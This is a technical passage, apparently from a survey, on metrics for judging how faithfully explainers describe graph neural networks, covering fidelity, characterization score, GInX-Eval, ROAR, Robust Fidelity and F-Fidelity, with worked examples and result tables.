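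Matching explanation sizes is also harder when one explainer scores edges and another scores nodes. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) converts edge explanations to node explanations by taking the endpoints of the highest-scoring edges. Three edges cover three nodes if they form a triangle, four if they form a path, and six if they don't touch, so the tester has to match the sizes again after the conversion.

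Comparing explanations of equal size shows how explainers rank against each other, but not whether any of them is good. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) compares explanations with random ones of the same sparsity. It applies one gradient-based explainer to a range of graph-learning methods and finds that only a few of the methods consistently gave explanations that did better than random edges. Pertinence makes a similar comparison at every step of a curve.

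### GraphFramEx and the characterization score

Amara and colleagues combine the two fidelities into a characterization score, a weighted harmonic mean:

$$C = \frac{w_+ + w_-}{\dfrac{w_+}{\mathrm{fid}_+} + \dfrac{w_-}{1-\mathrm{fid}_-}}$$

The weights $w_+$ and $w_-$ in the characterization score add up to 1, and a higher score is better. Suppose one explainer has a fidelity+ of 0.2 and a fidelity− of 0, while another has 0.6 and 0.4. The ordinary average of fidelity+ and one minus fidelity− is 0.6 for both. With equal weights, the characterization score is 0.33 for the first and 0.60 for the second, because the score is a harmonic mean, which stays low when either part is low. A user who cares mainly about sufficiency could set $w_-$ to 0.9, which would put the first explainer ahead, 0.71 to 0.60.

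The score requires both fidelities to lie between 0 and 1, which the signed probability forms don't guarantee. It also doesn't penalise large explanations, so in the accuracy form, an explanation that includes the whole graph gets a perfect score of 1 if removing every edge always changes the predicted class.

Because the characterization score combines averages, it also doesn't show how often a single explanation is both necessary and sufficient. Suppose half of an explainer's explanations are necessary but not sufficient, and the other half are sufficient but not necessary. Both fidelities are 0.5 in the accuracy form, and so is the characterization score. An explainer gets the same scores if half its explanations are both necessary and sufficient and the other half are neither.

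The benchmark covered twelve explainers on ten real datasets. Three don't use the neural network: one assigns random scores, one ranks edges by their distance from the classified node, and one uses PageRank, a measure of how well connected a node is. Amara and colleagues explained 100 test nodes per dataset and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. Their main comparison used the top ten edges in four settings, which combined the true or predicted class with hard or soft masks.

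Saliency had the best characterization score overall and was the best at finding necessary explanations. Occlusion, Grad-CAM and PageRank were better at finding sufficient ones. Occlusion removes each edge in turn and records the change. It also ranked first for the predicted class with hard masks, but took about 10,000 times as long as Saliency. On eBay transactions that the network had correctly identified as fraudulent, GNNExplainer performed far better than the other explainers. PageRank was best on synthetic graphs but not on real ones. Amara and colleagues conclude that no explainer is best on every dimension.

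Most of the explainers had a fidelity− close to 0, but only Saliency, Occlusion and the distance baseline reached a fidelity+ above 0.6 in any setting. A low fidelity− may be easy to get when the network relies mostly on a node's own features. In Llorente and colleagues' Cora experiment, 73 per cent of nodes kept their class with no neighbours at all, so an empty explanation would have had a fidelity− of only 0.27. A high fidelity+ can also be misleading. The distance baseline selects the ten nearest edges, and removing them can cut a node off from most of its surroundings. This may change the prediction without showing which of those edges the network used.

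### A common form for faithfulness metrics

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, show that the fidelity scores and several related metrics differ in just two choices: which changes to the graph they allow, and how they measure the effect on the output. For an explanation $R$ with complement $C$, meaning the rest of the graph, they define

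$$\mathrm{Suf}(R) = \mathbb{E}_{G'\sim p_R}\big[d(G,G')\big], \qquad \mathrm{Nec}(R) = \mathbb{E}_{G'\sim p_C}\big[d(G,G')\big]$$

Here $d$ measures how much the network's output differs between the original graph $G$ and the altered graph $G'$. The distribution $p_R$ produces graphs that keep the explanation and change the rest, and $p_C$ does the reverse. A sufficient explanation has a low Suf, and a necessary one has a high Nec. Azzolin and colleagues rescale both so that higher is better, and take their harmonic mean as the degree of faithfulness.

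Fidelity− is the case where $p_R$ always deletes the whole complement and $d$ is the change in the predicted class's probability. Robust versions of fidelity delete random parts of the complement, and Agarwal and colleagues' zeroing test compares all the class probabilities. An insertion curve also fits this form, where each step has its own explanation and its own value of Suf.

Azzolin and colleagues prove that the choice of changes can shift the score by as much as $d$ allows. Suppose deleting everything except a nitro group leaves the output unchanged, so the nitro group is perfectly sufficient by that test. If attaching it to some other structure changes the prediction completely, a test that always makes this substitution gives the nitro group the worst possible score. The proof requires only that such a graph exists.

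The score also depends on how change is measured. If the probabilities of three classes go from (0.5, 0.5, 0) to (0.5, 0, 0.5), a fidelity score for the first class is zero because its probability hasn't changed, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the full distributions, is infinite. Azzolin and colleagues recommend strict measures for high-stakes uses and looser ones where only the predicted class matters.

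They also tested this on modular networks, in which a detector selects a subgraph to serve as the explanation and a classifier makes the prediction from it. The table gives rescaled sufficiency (100 would be perfect) on Motif2, a synthetic dataset of small shapes attached to larger base graphs. The "new" graphs have base graphs of a kind absent from training.

| Network | Familiar graphs, swapping and deleting | Familiar graphs, deleting only | New graphs, swapping and deleting | New graphs, deleting only |
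|---|---|---|---|---|
| LECI | 81 | 82 | 83 | 88 |
| GSAT | 78 | 84 | 76 | 79 |
| CIGA | 65 | 73 | 85 | 86 |

"Swapping" replaces the complement with one from another graph, and "deleting" removes random edges from it. On both familiar and new graphs, the top-ranked network changes when only deletion is allowed. But the gaps between the networks' scores are small compared with the variation between training runs, which reached 9 points for CIGA. The ranking changed in only two of the six comparisons across three datasets, both on Motif2. The proof shows that the metrics can disagree completely, but the experiment is weaker evidence that they often do.

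### Irrelevant edges in an explanation

Fidelity+ doesn't penalise an explanation for including edges that don't affect the prediction. Azzolin and colleagues give the example of a one-layer network that classifies the first node in a line of nodes. Only the edge from the second node can affect the prediction. An explanation with that edge alone gets the same fidelity+ as one with every edge, because removing either set of edges leaves the first node without neighbours. The robust version of fidelity+ has the same fault.

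Restricting the list to edges whose messages can reach the target would exclude the useless edges in this example, but not edges whose messages reach it without affecting the output. Comparing explanations of equal size helps more, since a useless edge then takes the place of another edge. Useless edges worsen a deletion curve only if they rank above useful ones, in which case the curve stays flat while the tester removes them.

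Azzolin and colleagues propose removing a fixed number of edges, $b$, at random from the explanation. If $r$ of its $|R|$ edges are relevant, the probability of hitting at least one of them is

$$1 - \binom{|R|-r}{b}\Big/\binom{|R|}{b}$$

With two relevant edges and $b = 2$, this is 0.83 for an explanation of four edges and 0.38 for one of ten, so padding an explanation with irrelevant edges lowers the score. The number $b$ must not grow with the explanation, or the extra deletions would cancel this penalty. It shouldn't depend on the size of the individual graph either. Suppose an explanation has two edges, only one of which matters, and $b$ is 10 per cent of the graph's edge count. In a 10-edge graph, one edge of the explanation is deleted, and it is the relevant one half the time. In a 20-edge graph, both are deleted, so the relevant edge is always removed. They therefore set $b$ as a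 share of the average graph size in the dataset.

Expanding GSAT's explanations for Motif2 from the top 30 per cent of edges to the top 90 per cent lowered the new score from 54 to 34, while robust fidelity+ rose from 18 to 21. The budget $b$ was 30 per cent of the average graph, enough to remove nearly all of a typical smaller explanation but only a third of a larger one. The new score fell in the same way with budgets of 3 and 5 per cent. Larger explanations also generally score lower on it, because adding edges that matter only slightly makes the test less likely to remove the important ones.

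### When perfect faithfulness is uninformative

Azzolin and colleagues also question whether faithfulness is always a sensible goal. They call an explanation strictly faithful if changing the rest of the graph never affects the output and changing the explanation always does. They consider injective networks, which always give different outputs for different computation graphs. GINs are designed to have this property because it lets a network tell more graphs apart.

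In an injective network, changing any node or edge that can influence the prediction changes the output at least slightly. A strictly sufficient explanation must therefore include all of these nodes and edges, and a strictly necessary one can't include anything else. The only strictly faithful explanation is the entire computation graph. For a molecule, this is the whole molecule whatever the network has learned, so the explanation contains no information about the network's weights.

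The result doesn't apply to the accuracy forms of fidelity, since a small change in probability may leave the predicted class the same. Azzolin and colleagues also acknowledge that smaller explanations can be informative if we accept approximate faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg wanted. An insertion curve suits this approach because it shows how small an explanation can be for a given loss. For an injective network, the curve can't match the original output exactly until the last edge is restored, but it may come within 0.01 after three edges. It's also uncertain how widely the theorem applies in practice, because Azzolin and colleagues note that other research has questioned whether networks can learn to be truly injective.

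Modular networks can in principle have small, strictly faithful explanations, provided the classifier receives only the explanation and the detector always selects the same subgraph when the rest of the graph changes. Existing designs often let other information reach the classifier. One fix, pooling nodes in the final readout according to their importance in the explanation, improved faithfulness in 10 of 15 cases. Forcing irrelevant parts to score exactly zero helped one network, RAGE, but cut GSAT's accuracy on Motif2 from 92 to 53 per cent, probably because exact zeros make training difficult.

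These faithfulness scores also depend on a cutoff. Azzolin and colleagues compute them with the top 30, 60 and 90 per cent of edges and report the best of the three, so two networks' scores may come from explanations of very different sizes.

On a dataset of molecules and another of film-review sentences, LECI and GSAT gave nearly every edge the same score, and an ordinary GIN was about as accurate as they were. Azzolin and colleagues suspect that these tasks depend on the whole graph. If so, pushing a network to rely on a small part of the graph could reduce both accuracy and faithfulness.

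They find a stronger case for faithfulness in networks that have to work on new kinds of graphs. Even if the detector selects exactly the right subgraph, the prediction can change with the rest of the graph unless that subgraph is strictly sufficient. Across nine combinations of network and dataset, those with higher combined scores for faithfulness and selecting the right subgraph had a smaller gap between familiar and new graphs in the probability they gave the correct label (correlation −0.83).

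## Removal creates inputs the model was not trained on

Insertion and deletion curves and fidelity scores all depend on a network's output for damaged inputs. Suppose a network gives a molecule a 0.95 probability of being mutagenic, and deleting the bonds of its nitro group lowers this to 0.40. The network may have relied on the nitro group. But the damaged molecule also has two unattached oxygen atoms, which no training molecule had, and the output may have fallen for that reason alone. The curve would look the same in either case. Researchers call such an input out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data.

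### Evidence from images

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A ResNet50 network that classified 76.68 per cent of the intact photographs correctly classified only 0.5 per cent of the damaged ones correctly. They then trained new networks from scratch on photographs with the same kind of damage, and these reached 63.53 per cent. Therefore, only about 13 of the 76 percentage points that the first network lost reflect missing information.

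The pattern of the missing pixels matters as well as their number. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* found that removing pixels in random order at first lowered VGG16's output faster than removing them in Grad-CAM's order. Grad-CAM highlights large connected areas, whereas random removal leaves isolated holes across the image. The explainers that did best in this test, such as plain gradients, also highlight scattered pixels. Removing pixels at random from within the area that Grad-CAM ranked highest worked better than both Grad-CAM's own order and the fully random one. The location of the pixels therefore mattered, but an explainer could also do better just by scattering them.

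Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The tester ranks the pixels of every training and test image, replaces the top fraction, trains a new network on the damaged training images and measures its accuracy on the damaged test images. A good ranking makes accuracy fall quickly. With 18 explainers, five levels of removal, three image collections and five repetitions, this took about 1,350 training runs. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than a random order. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which combine gradients from many noisy copies of an image, did much better.

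Retraining creates a new problem, because the new network can learn to identify the class from the shape of the removed region. For example, if an explainer marks exactly the pixels of a bird, removing them leaves a bird-shaped hole. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* proposed an alternative called ROAD, which fills each missing pixel with a noisy average of its neighbours. This makes the holes harder to detect, and it needs no retraining. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that both ROAR and ROAD are biased towards blurry attributions.

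### Why graphs may suffer more

A chemical bond is either present or absent, so a tester can't partly remove it the way they can blur or dim a pixel. Software can give the bond's edge in the graph a weight of 0.5, but a network trained on ordinary molecules had no such edges in its training data.

Removal can also disconnect a graph. Deleting one bond in a chain splits a molecule in two, and messages can no longer pass between the parts. An image with missing pixels, by contrast, keeps its full grid, so a filter can still pass over every position. Deleting a bond may also produce a chemically impossible structure. If the dataset includes hydrogen atoms as nodes, deleting a carbon–hydrogen bond leaves a hydrogen atom attached to nothing and a carbon atom with one bond too few.

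Keeping only the explanation changes the input even more. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, point out that a nitro group has only two internal edges, while molecules in their version of MUTAG average about 30 atoms. If the readout sums the node states, a three-atom fragment may give the final layer a total far below any it received in training.

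To check whether such fragments are unusual, Zheng and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input, to represent the adjacency matrices of BA-2Motifs graphs as points in a plane. Both the attached shapes alone and the graphs without them landed far from the complete graphs. This confirms that the fragments look different, but it doesn't show that the classifier performs badly on them.

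In a GIN trained on MUTAG, *GInX-Eval* found that the internal representations of explanations for toxic molecules were closer to those of non-toxic molecules. The paper attributes this to the network's lack of training on such small graphs. It could also mean that the network needs more than the fragment to recognise a toxic molecule, in which case the low output would be informative about the explanation.

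### Fine-tuning at every level: GInX-Eval

*GInX-Eval* adapts ROAR to graphs, with fine-tuning in place of training from scratch. The procedure has four steps:

1. Score the edges of every training and test graph with the explainer.
2. Remove the highest-scoring fraction $t$ of the edges from each graph.
3. Continue training the original network on the damaged training graphs, for up to 200 epochs (passes through the data), which is as long as the original training.
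4. Measure its accuracy on the damaged test graphs, then repeat for the next value of $t$.

The GInX score is the error rate at each level:

$$\mathrm{GInX}(t) = 1 - \mathrm{TestAcc}(t)$$

A high score means that the network couldn't make up for the missing edges even with further training. The score compares predictions with the true label, whereas RISE's curves follow the network's original prediction. A GIN with an accuracy of 0.907 on MUTAG therefore starts with a score of 0.093, not zero, before the tester removes anything.

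A second score, EdgeRank, rewards explainers that put the most informative edges first:

$$\mathrm{EdgeRank} = \sum_{t=0,\,0.1,\dots,0.8}(1-t)\,\big[\mathrm{GInX}(t+0.1)-\mathrm{GInX}(t)\big]$$

If removing 90 per cent of the edges raises the error by 0.3, EdgeRank is 0.30 when the whole rise comes in the first step and 0.06 when it comes in the last. Rearranging the sum gives

$$\mathrm{EdgeRank} = 0.1\sum_{k=1}^{8}\mathrm{GInX}(k/10) + 0.2\,\mathrm{GInX}(0.9) - \mathrm{GInX}(0)$$

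This is the average rise in error over the nine levels, with the last level counted twice. EdgeRank is therefore a deletion area for the fine-tuned networks, and it depends on both the total loss of accuracy and the order of the edges.

### Hard and soft removal

*GInX-Eval* removes edges in two ways. Hard removal takes them out of the graph, along with some nodes. Soft removal keeps the graph intact and sets the weights of those edges to zero. On MUTAG, with 90 per cent of the edges removed, soft removal lowered the fine-tuned network's accuracy by only 10 per cent, and on some datasets the drop was below one percentage point.

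Soft removal has so little effect partly because it does not stop the messages. In the paper's GIN variant, a message is the neighbour's state plus a term computed from the edge weight. Setting the weight to zero changes that term, but the neighbour's state is still passed on. In the GAT, the edge weight is only one of two parts of the attention score, so setting it to zero does not stop the message either. The main results use hard removal.

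### The Truth, Random and Inverse orders

Three artificial rankings serve as a check on the method. *Truth* puts the annotated edges first, *Inverse* puts them last, and *Random* ignores them. The check uses BA-HouseGrid, a synthetic dataset in which the network has to tell whether a random graph has "house" shapes or grids attached.

Without fine-tuning, accuracy fell for all three orders, including Inverse, which removes the supposedly uninformative edges first. A tester who saw only the Inverse curve might think those edges were important. With fine-tuning, accuracy did not fall for Inverse, but it dropped sharply for Truth after the first 10 per cent of edges were removed and began to drop for Random after 20 per cent.

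The same pattern appeared on MUTAG, but the size of the effect is unclear because the paper's appendix gives two different figures. According to one passage, hard removal of 90 per cent of the edges in the Truth order reduced accuracy by 0.18 with fine-tuning and 0.25 without it. Another passage, referring to the same plot, gives the drop with fine-tuning as 28 per cent. That figure may come from the curve without fine-tuning, since 0.25 is about 28 per cent of the original accuracy of 0.907.

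If 0.18 is correct, unfamiliar inputs account for only 0.07 of the loss, far less than Hooker and colleagues found on ImageNet. This gives little support to the idea that the problem is worse for graphs, although a network with two classes can't fall as far as one with a thousand. The 90 per cent level is also a poor test of the annotation. The annotated groups make up only about 4 per cent of the edges in MUTAG, so the Truth order doesn't specify which of the others to remove first.

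### Explainers that did no better than random

*GInX-Eval* then tested explainers on six datasets. On most of them, the gradient-based methods (Saliency, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM) and Occlusion did no better than edges chosen at random. GNNExplainer did better, as did PGMExplainer, which fits a probabilistic model to the effects of random changes in the input. The paper is inconsistent about PGExplainer and RCExplainer (not the RC-Explainer of Wang, Wu and colleagues). It lists both among the methods that are no better than random, but later reports that both perform well on the GInX score.

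These results conflict with the survey by Yuan and colleagues, where most explainers had better fidelity scores than random edges. Yuan and colleagues took this as evidence that fidelity was a sound measure, but that conclusion assumes the explainers are better than random, which the measure was supposed to establish.

The random baseline in *GInX-Eval* is also hard to interpret. On every dataset except Benzene, Random lowered accuracy about as much as Truth did. The paper attributes this to random removal taking out a few annotated edges, which is enough to spoil the pattern. Whatever the reason, an explainer has little room to beat random on a test that barely separates the annotated edges from random ones. The failure of Integrated Gradients is therefore weaker evidence against it than it first appears.

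Explainers also differ in how many edges they give a nonzero score, and edges tied at zero have no meaningful order. *GInX-Eval* therefore chooses a cutoff for each dataset based on the size of the annotated explanations: 10 per cent for MUTAG, 20 per cent for Benzene and 30 per cent for BA-2Motifs.

### Removing only a small part: Robust Fidelity

Zheng and colleagues leave the network alone and make the damage smaller. They argue that a tester often can't retrain the network, for instance when it is available only as a black box. Instead of removing the whole explanation $S$ from the graph $G$, they remove a random sample of its edges. Writing $E_\alpha$ for an operation that selects each edge independently with probability $\alpha$, and $f_y$ for the probability of the correct label, their scores are

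$$\mathrm{Fid}_{\alpha_1,+} = \mathbb{E}\big[f_y(G) - f_y(G\setminus E_{\alpha_1}(S))\big], \qquad \mathrm{Fid}_{\alpha_2,-} = \mathbb{E}\big[f_y(G) - f_y(S\cup E_{\alpha_2}(G\setminus S))\big]$$

With $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$, these are the ordinary fidelity scores. Zheng and colleagues use $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.9$, so each test removes about a tenth of the eligible edges, and they average over 50 random samples. They call $\alpha$ an "erasure probability", but in the second score it is the probability of keeping an edge. In the autoencoder's plane, the graphs with these few edges removed lay among the originals.

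Small explanations give small scores under this scheme. A nitro group's two edges are both kept 81 per cent of the time, so even if losing either one lowered the output by 0.5, the average score would be only 0.095. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't remove fidelity's bias toward larger explanations.

One test of the scores makes the annotated explanation worse in steps by removing some of its edges and adding edges from elsewhere. The number of edge changes, called the edit distance, gives the correct ranking of the resulting explanations. Fidelity+ should fall as the edit distance grows, for a rank correlation of −1, and fidelity− should rise, for a correlation of +1. Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid are synthetic node-classification tasks with rings or grids attached to a tree.

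| Network and dataset | Ordinary fidelity+ (−1 is best) | Robust fidelity+ (−1 is best) | Ordinary fidelity− (+1 is best) | Robust fidelity− (+1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Tree-Cycles | 0.229 | −0.990 | −0.210 | 0.990 |
| GCN, Tree-Grid | 0.095 | −1.000 | 0.457 | 1.000 |
| GCN, BA-2Motifs | −0.924 | −1.000 | 0.819 | 1.000 |
| GCN, MUTAG | −0.190 | −1.000 | −0.276 | 1.000 |
| GIN, Tree-Cycles | 0.200 | −1.000 | −0.229 | 1.000 |
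| GIN, Tree-Grid | 1.000 | 1.000 | −1.000 | −0.993 |
| GIN, BA-2Motifs | −0.838 | −1.000 | 0.905 | 1.000 |
| GIN, MUTAG | −1.000 | −1.000 | 0.886 | 1.000 |

The robust scores recover the order almost perfectly in seven of the eight rows, while ordinary fidelity+ has the wrong sign in four. This is a large improvement, but it is measured against the annotations. Zheng and colleagues assume that the networks, being accurate, use the annotated shapes, but the two MUTAG networks misclassify nearly a fifth of the test molecules.

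In the Tree-Grid row for the GIN, both kinds of score rank the explanations in almost exactly the reverse of the order the annotation implies. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the GIN generalises poorly on this task, but its test accuracy was 0.97. The GIN may instead classify nodes without relying on the grid in the way the annotation assumes, in which case a faithful measure should disagree with the annotation.

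In one MUTAG molecule, keeping only the annotated explanation lowered the original probability by 0.627, while keeping only a deliberately wrong one didn't lower it at all. The wrong explanation therefore did better on ordinary fidelity, but the annotated one did better on the robust scores. When the tester kept the annotated explanation and about 90 per cent of the other edges, the probability still fell by 0.303. Either the network used some of those other edges, or light random damage was enough to change its output.

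### Preparing the network for damage: F-Fidelity

F-Fidelity, short for fine-tuned fidelity, addresses the second possibility. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, combine random partial removal with fine-tuning. They first train a copy of the network on inputs with randomly chosen parts missing, up to a share $\beta$ of each input. With $P_\beta$ for the random mask and $\mathcal{L}$ for the usual training loss, the copy minimises

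$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(x - P_\beta\odot x),\, y)\big]$$

The masks don't depend on any explainer, so the same fine-tuned copy of the model can be used to test every explainer, and the holes in the training inputs carry no information about the class.

The tester then removes random parts of the explanation, but never more than the copy met in training. For an input with $n$ units and an explanation of $s$ units, the numbers removed are

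$$\text{from the explanation: } \min(\alpha s,\ \beta n), \qquad \text{from the rest: } \min(\alpha(n-s),\ \beta n)$$

In both expressions $\alpha$ is the share removed, unlike $\alpha_2$ in Robust Fidelity. The defaults are $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$. The scores compare accuracy before and after removal:

$$\mathrm{FFid}^{\pm} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big(f_r(x_i)=y_i\big) - P\big(f_r(\chi^{\pm}(x_i))=y_i\big)\Big]$$

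Here $f_r$ is the fine-tuned copy, $M$ is the number of examples, $\chi^{+}$ removes random units from the explanation, and $\chi^{-}$ removes random units from the rest of the input.

The experiments covered images, time series and text, but not graphs. They added increasing amounts of random noise to an existing explainer's scores, on the assumption that more noise makes an explanation worse. The table shows how well each test ranked the explanations by noise level for a ResNet when the test removed the important pixels. A correlation of −1 is perfect.

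| Test | CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fidelity | −0.68 | 0.81 | −0.69 | −0.97 |
| ROAR | −0.66 | 0.99 | −0.83 | 0.63 |
| Robust Fidelity | −1.00 | 0.20 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | −1.00 | −0.60 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, ordinary fidelity and ROAR both gave noisier explanations better scores, even though ROAR retrains the model. This may be the effect that *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* found on ImageNet, because noise breaks Grad-CAM's connected areas into scattered pixels. When the tests instead kept the important pixels and removed the rest, all four ranked the explanations in the correct order.

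F-Fidelity made little difference on text, where ordinary fidelity already worked well. Zheng and colleagues trace this to how sensitive each network is to missing input. With a random 10 per cent of the pixels missing, the original ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 73.23 to 41.81 per cent, while the fine-tuned copy's was 72.97 per cent. A text classifier's accuracy fell only from 82.45 to 79.82 per cent with 10 per cent of the words missing, without fine-tuning. They recommend checking this sensitivity before choosing a test. The same check would be easy to run on a graph network by deleting random edges.

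The limit on removals can also reveal the size of the correct explanation. Suppose 20 of 100 units matter equally and the explainer ranks them first. With the default settings, an explanation of 10 units loses five relevant units and one of 20 loses ten. An explanation of 40 units also loses ten, but on average only five are relevant, so the score peaks at the correct size of 20. Zheng and colleagues prove a general version of this result, but it holds only if the ranking is correct. The peak can also be unclear. If only ten units mattered, explanations of 10 and 20 units would both lose five relevant ones on average.

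### A different network from the one being explained

ROAR, GInX-Eval and F-Fidelity all measure a different network from the one the explainer described. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more an indicator of how well an explainer finds the key features of the *dataset* than a measure of a particular model.

A small experiment that Hooker and colleagues use to support retraining shows the difference. They generated data with 16 features:

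$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}, \qquad y = 1 \text{ if } z > 0$$

Only four entries of $a$ are non-zero, so only four of the 16 features carry the signal $z$. The much larger noise term $\eta$ affects all 16. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and removed the 12 uninformative features first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but when they retrained the model it stayed level until all 12 were gone. They conclude that only retraining shows that this ranking is the worst possible one.

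But the fitted model uses those 12 features. They let it estimate the noise $\eta$ and subtract it from the four features that carry the signal, so least squares generally gives them non-zero weights. When they are set to zero, the model can no longer subtract the noise correctly, and accuracy falls. A retrained model can learn to cancel the noise using the four signal features alone. The ranking is therefore wrong about where the information is, but the fall in accuracy correctly shows that the original model depended on the top-ranked features.

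The Inverse order in *GInX-Eval* has the same ambiguity. The annotation marks its edges as uninformative, but the original network may still have used them. Accuracy recovers after fine-tuning, which shows that a network can be accurate without these edges, but not whether the original network used them.

Retraining can also hide the importance of edges when other edges carry the same information. Suppose a network detects mutagenic molecules by their nitro groups, and most of those molecules also share a certain pattern of rings. Removing the nitro groups would ruin the original network's predictions, but a fine-tuned network can learn to use the rings instead and stay accurate. A faithful explainer would then get a poor GInX score, and random removal could get a better one because it damages both the nitro groups and the rings. *GInX-Eval* acknowledges that accuracy can stay level until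 the last of the correlated edges is removed. Ordinary curves are also affected by this kind of redundancy.

The pattern of removed parts can reveal the class in graphs as well as in images. Suppose an explainer marks the ring bonds in every molecule that contains benzene, and scattered bonds in the others. A network fine-tuned on molecules with the marked bonds removed could learn to recognise the missing ring, so its accuracy would stay high even though the explainer had marked the right bonds.

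F-Fidelity avoids this leak, and its random masking is milder than removing the top-ranked parts from every training example. But the fine-tuned copy can still differ noticeably from the original. On a dataset of mechanical faults, fine-tuning raised one network's accuracy on unmasked inputs from 82.22 to 86.39 per cent, so at least 4 per cent of its predictions changed. Zheng and colleagues also found that a larger $\beta$ made the copy more robust but reduced its agreement with the original.

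One way around the problem is to train the network on inputs with missing parts. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) does this for a language model, with no loss of performance on 16 datasets. People can then use, explain and test the same network. This works only for those who control the original training, and it can't help with a network already in use.

Computing time is another obstacle. Fine-tuning a GIN on MUTAG took about 67 seconds, so ten levels with five random seeds take nearly an hour for each explainer. The explainer must also score every training graph, which can take much longer for slow methods such as SubgraphX. *GInX-Eval* therefore describes its method as a tool for occasional validation. Robust Fidelity needs no training, but its 50 samples made it four to 17 times slower than ordinary fidelity.

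### What the original curve still measures

A deletion curve still accurately records how one fixed network responds to one kind of removal, and Di Mauro and colleagues define deletion fidelity in these terms. If deleting the nitro group's bonds lowers the output from 0.95 to 0.40, that drop is the network's actual response, however strange the damaged molecule is. The out-of-distribution objection applies to the further claim that the network relied on those bonds in the intact molecule.

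An example that Zheng and colleagues use against ordinary fidelity can also support this reply. Their network classifies graphs by whether they contain a ring through all their nodes, but it outputs "no" for any graph with unusually few edges. The ring alone has too few edges, so keeping only the ring changes every "yes" to "no", which is the worst possible fidelity−. Zheng and colleagues regard the ring as the correct explanation and consider the score flawed. (They also calculate that a random selection of edges would score higher overall, although by their definitions a random half of the edges should tie with the ring.) But this network does need more than the ring to output "yes", and the score correctly reflects that.

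The reply is less helpful when almost any damage lowers the output, as it did for the Inverse order. The curve is then accurate but is weak evidence about the ranking. Comparing it with random orders removes the part of the fall that any deletion would cause, but only if the random orders do similar damage. Deleting ten neighbouring bonds may remove one corner of a molecule, while deleting ten random bonds may break it into many pieces. A fairer control for a connected explanation would be a random connected set of the same size.

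The two curves also differ in where the unfamiliar inputs fall. After one deletion, a molecule with 30 bonds is still mostly intact, so the objection applies least to the start of the deletion curve. An insertion curve starts with the least familiar graphs, and a good ranking gains most of its advantage there.

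## How far the scores depend on settings and can be optimised

Before drawing a curve, a tester has to choose a replacement value, a step size and an output to record. Each choice can change which explainer scores best, even if the network, inputs and feature rankings stay the same.

### Three choices that can reverse a comparison

When Møller and colleagues tested RISE and Integrated Gradients on ConvNeXt, an image classifier, the ranking seems to have depended on whether insertion and deletion used the same filling. With zeros for both, RISE's insertion AUC minus deletion AUC was 0.267, against 0.191 for Integrated Gradients. RISE also led with noise and with blur, so they describe the ranking as stable. In their main results, which use zeros for deletion and a blur for insertion, Integrated Gradients leads by 0.332 to 0.253.

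Fillings also differ in how much they hide. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) divides images into segments and compares eight ways of colouring them in. Filling each segment with its own average colour hid less from the classifier than filling them all with the same colour, whichever colour that was. The average colour hid even less when the segments were smaller, because a small segment is already nearly one colour, and a segment of a single pixel would not change at all.

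Step size can matter when there are few units. For a molecule with four bonds and an original output of 1.0, deleting bonds in one explainer's order might give outputs of 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, while another explainer's order gives 0.9, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. If the output is recorded after every bond, the deletion AUCs are 0.46 and 0.54, so the first explainer has the better (lower) score. Recording it only after every second bond changes the AUCs to 0.53 and 0.48, which reverses the ranking.

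*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* argues that accuracy is the wrong output to plot, even for a linear model. Suppose pixel $a$ adds 5 to the scores of both "cat" and "dog", pixel $b$ adds 3 to "cat" alone, and "dog" has a baseline score of 2. The model answers "cat", by 8 to 7. Removing $a$ lowers the "cat" score the most but doesn't change the answer, while removing $b$ changes it to "dog". An explainer that correctly ranks $a$ first for "cat" therefore does better than one that ranks $b$ first if the deletion curve plots the class score, but worse if it plots accuracy.

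### Agreement between images and between tests

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) checked whether these tests give consistent results, as psychologists do with questionnaires. They trained one network to 86 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They compared four explainers and an edge detector that ignores the network.

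One of their tests was AOPC, Samek and colleagues' deletion area, which they computed once removing the most relevant pixels first and once removing the least relevant first. Another test replaced 100 pixels one at a time and correlated each pixel's score with the change in output. They ran each test with two replacement values, the dataset's average colour and random colours.

To check whether a test ranks the explainers in the same order on every image, they used Krippendorff's alpha,

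$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between images and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means the same order on every image, and 0 means the orders are random. It is a demanding statistic. If one of two explainers wins on 60 images out of 100, alpha is only 0.04, and a win on 90 images gives 0.64. They also measured whether different tests agreed about the same explainer's maps.

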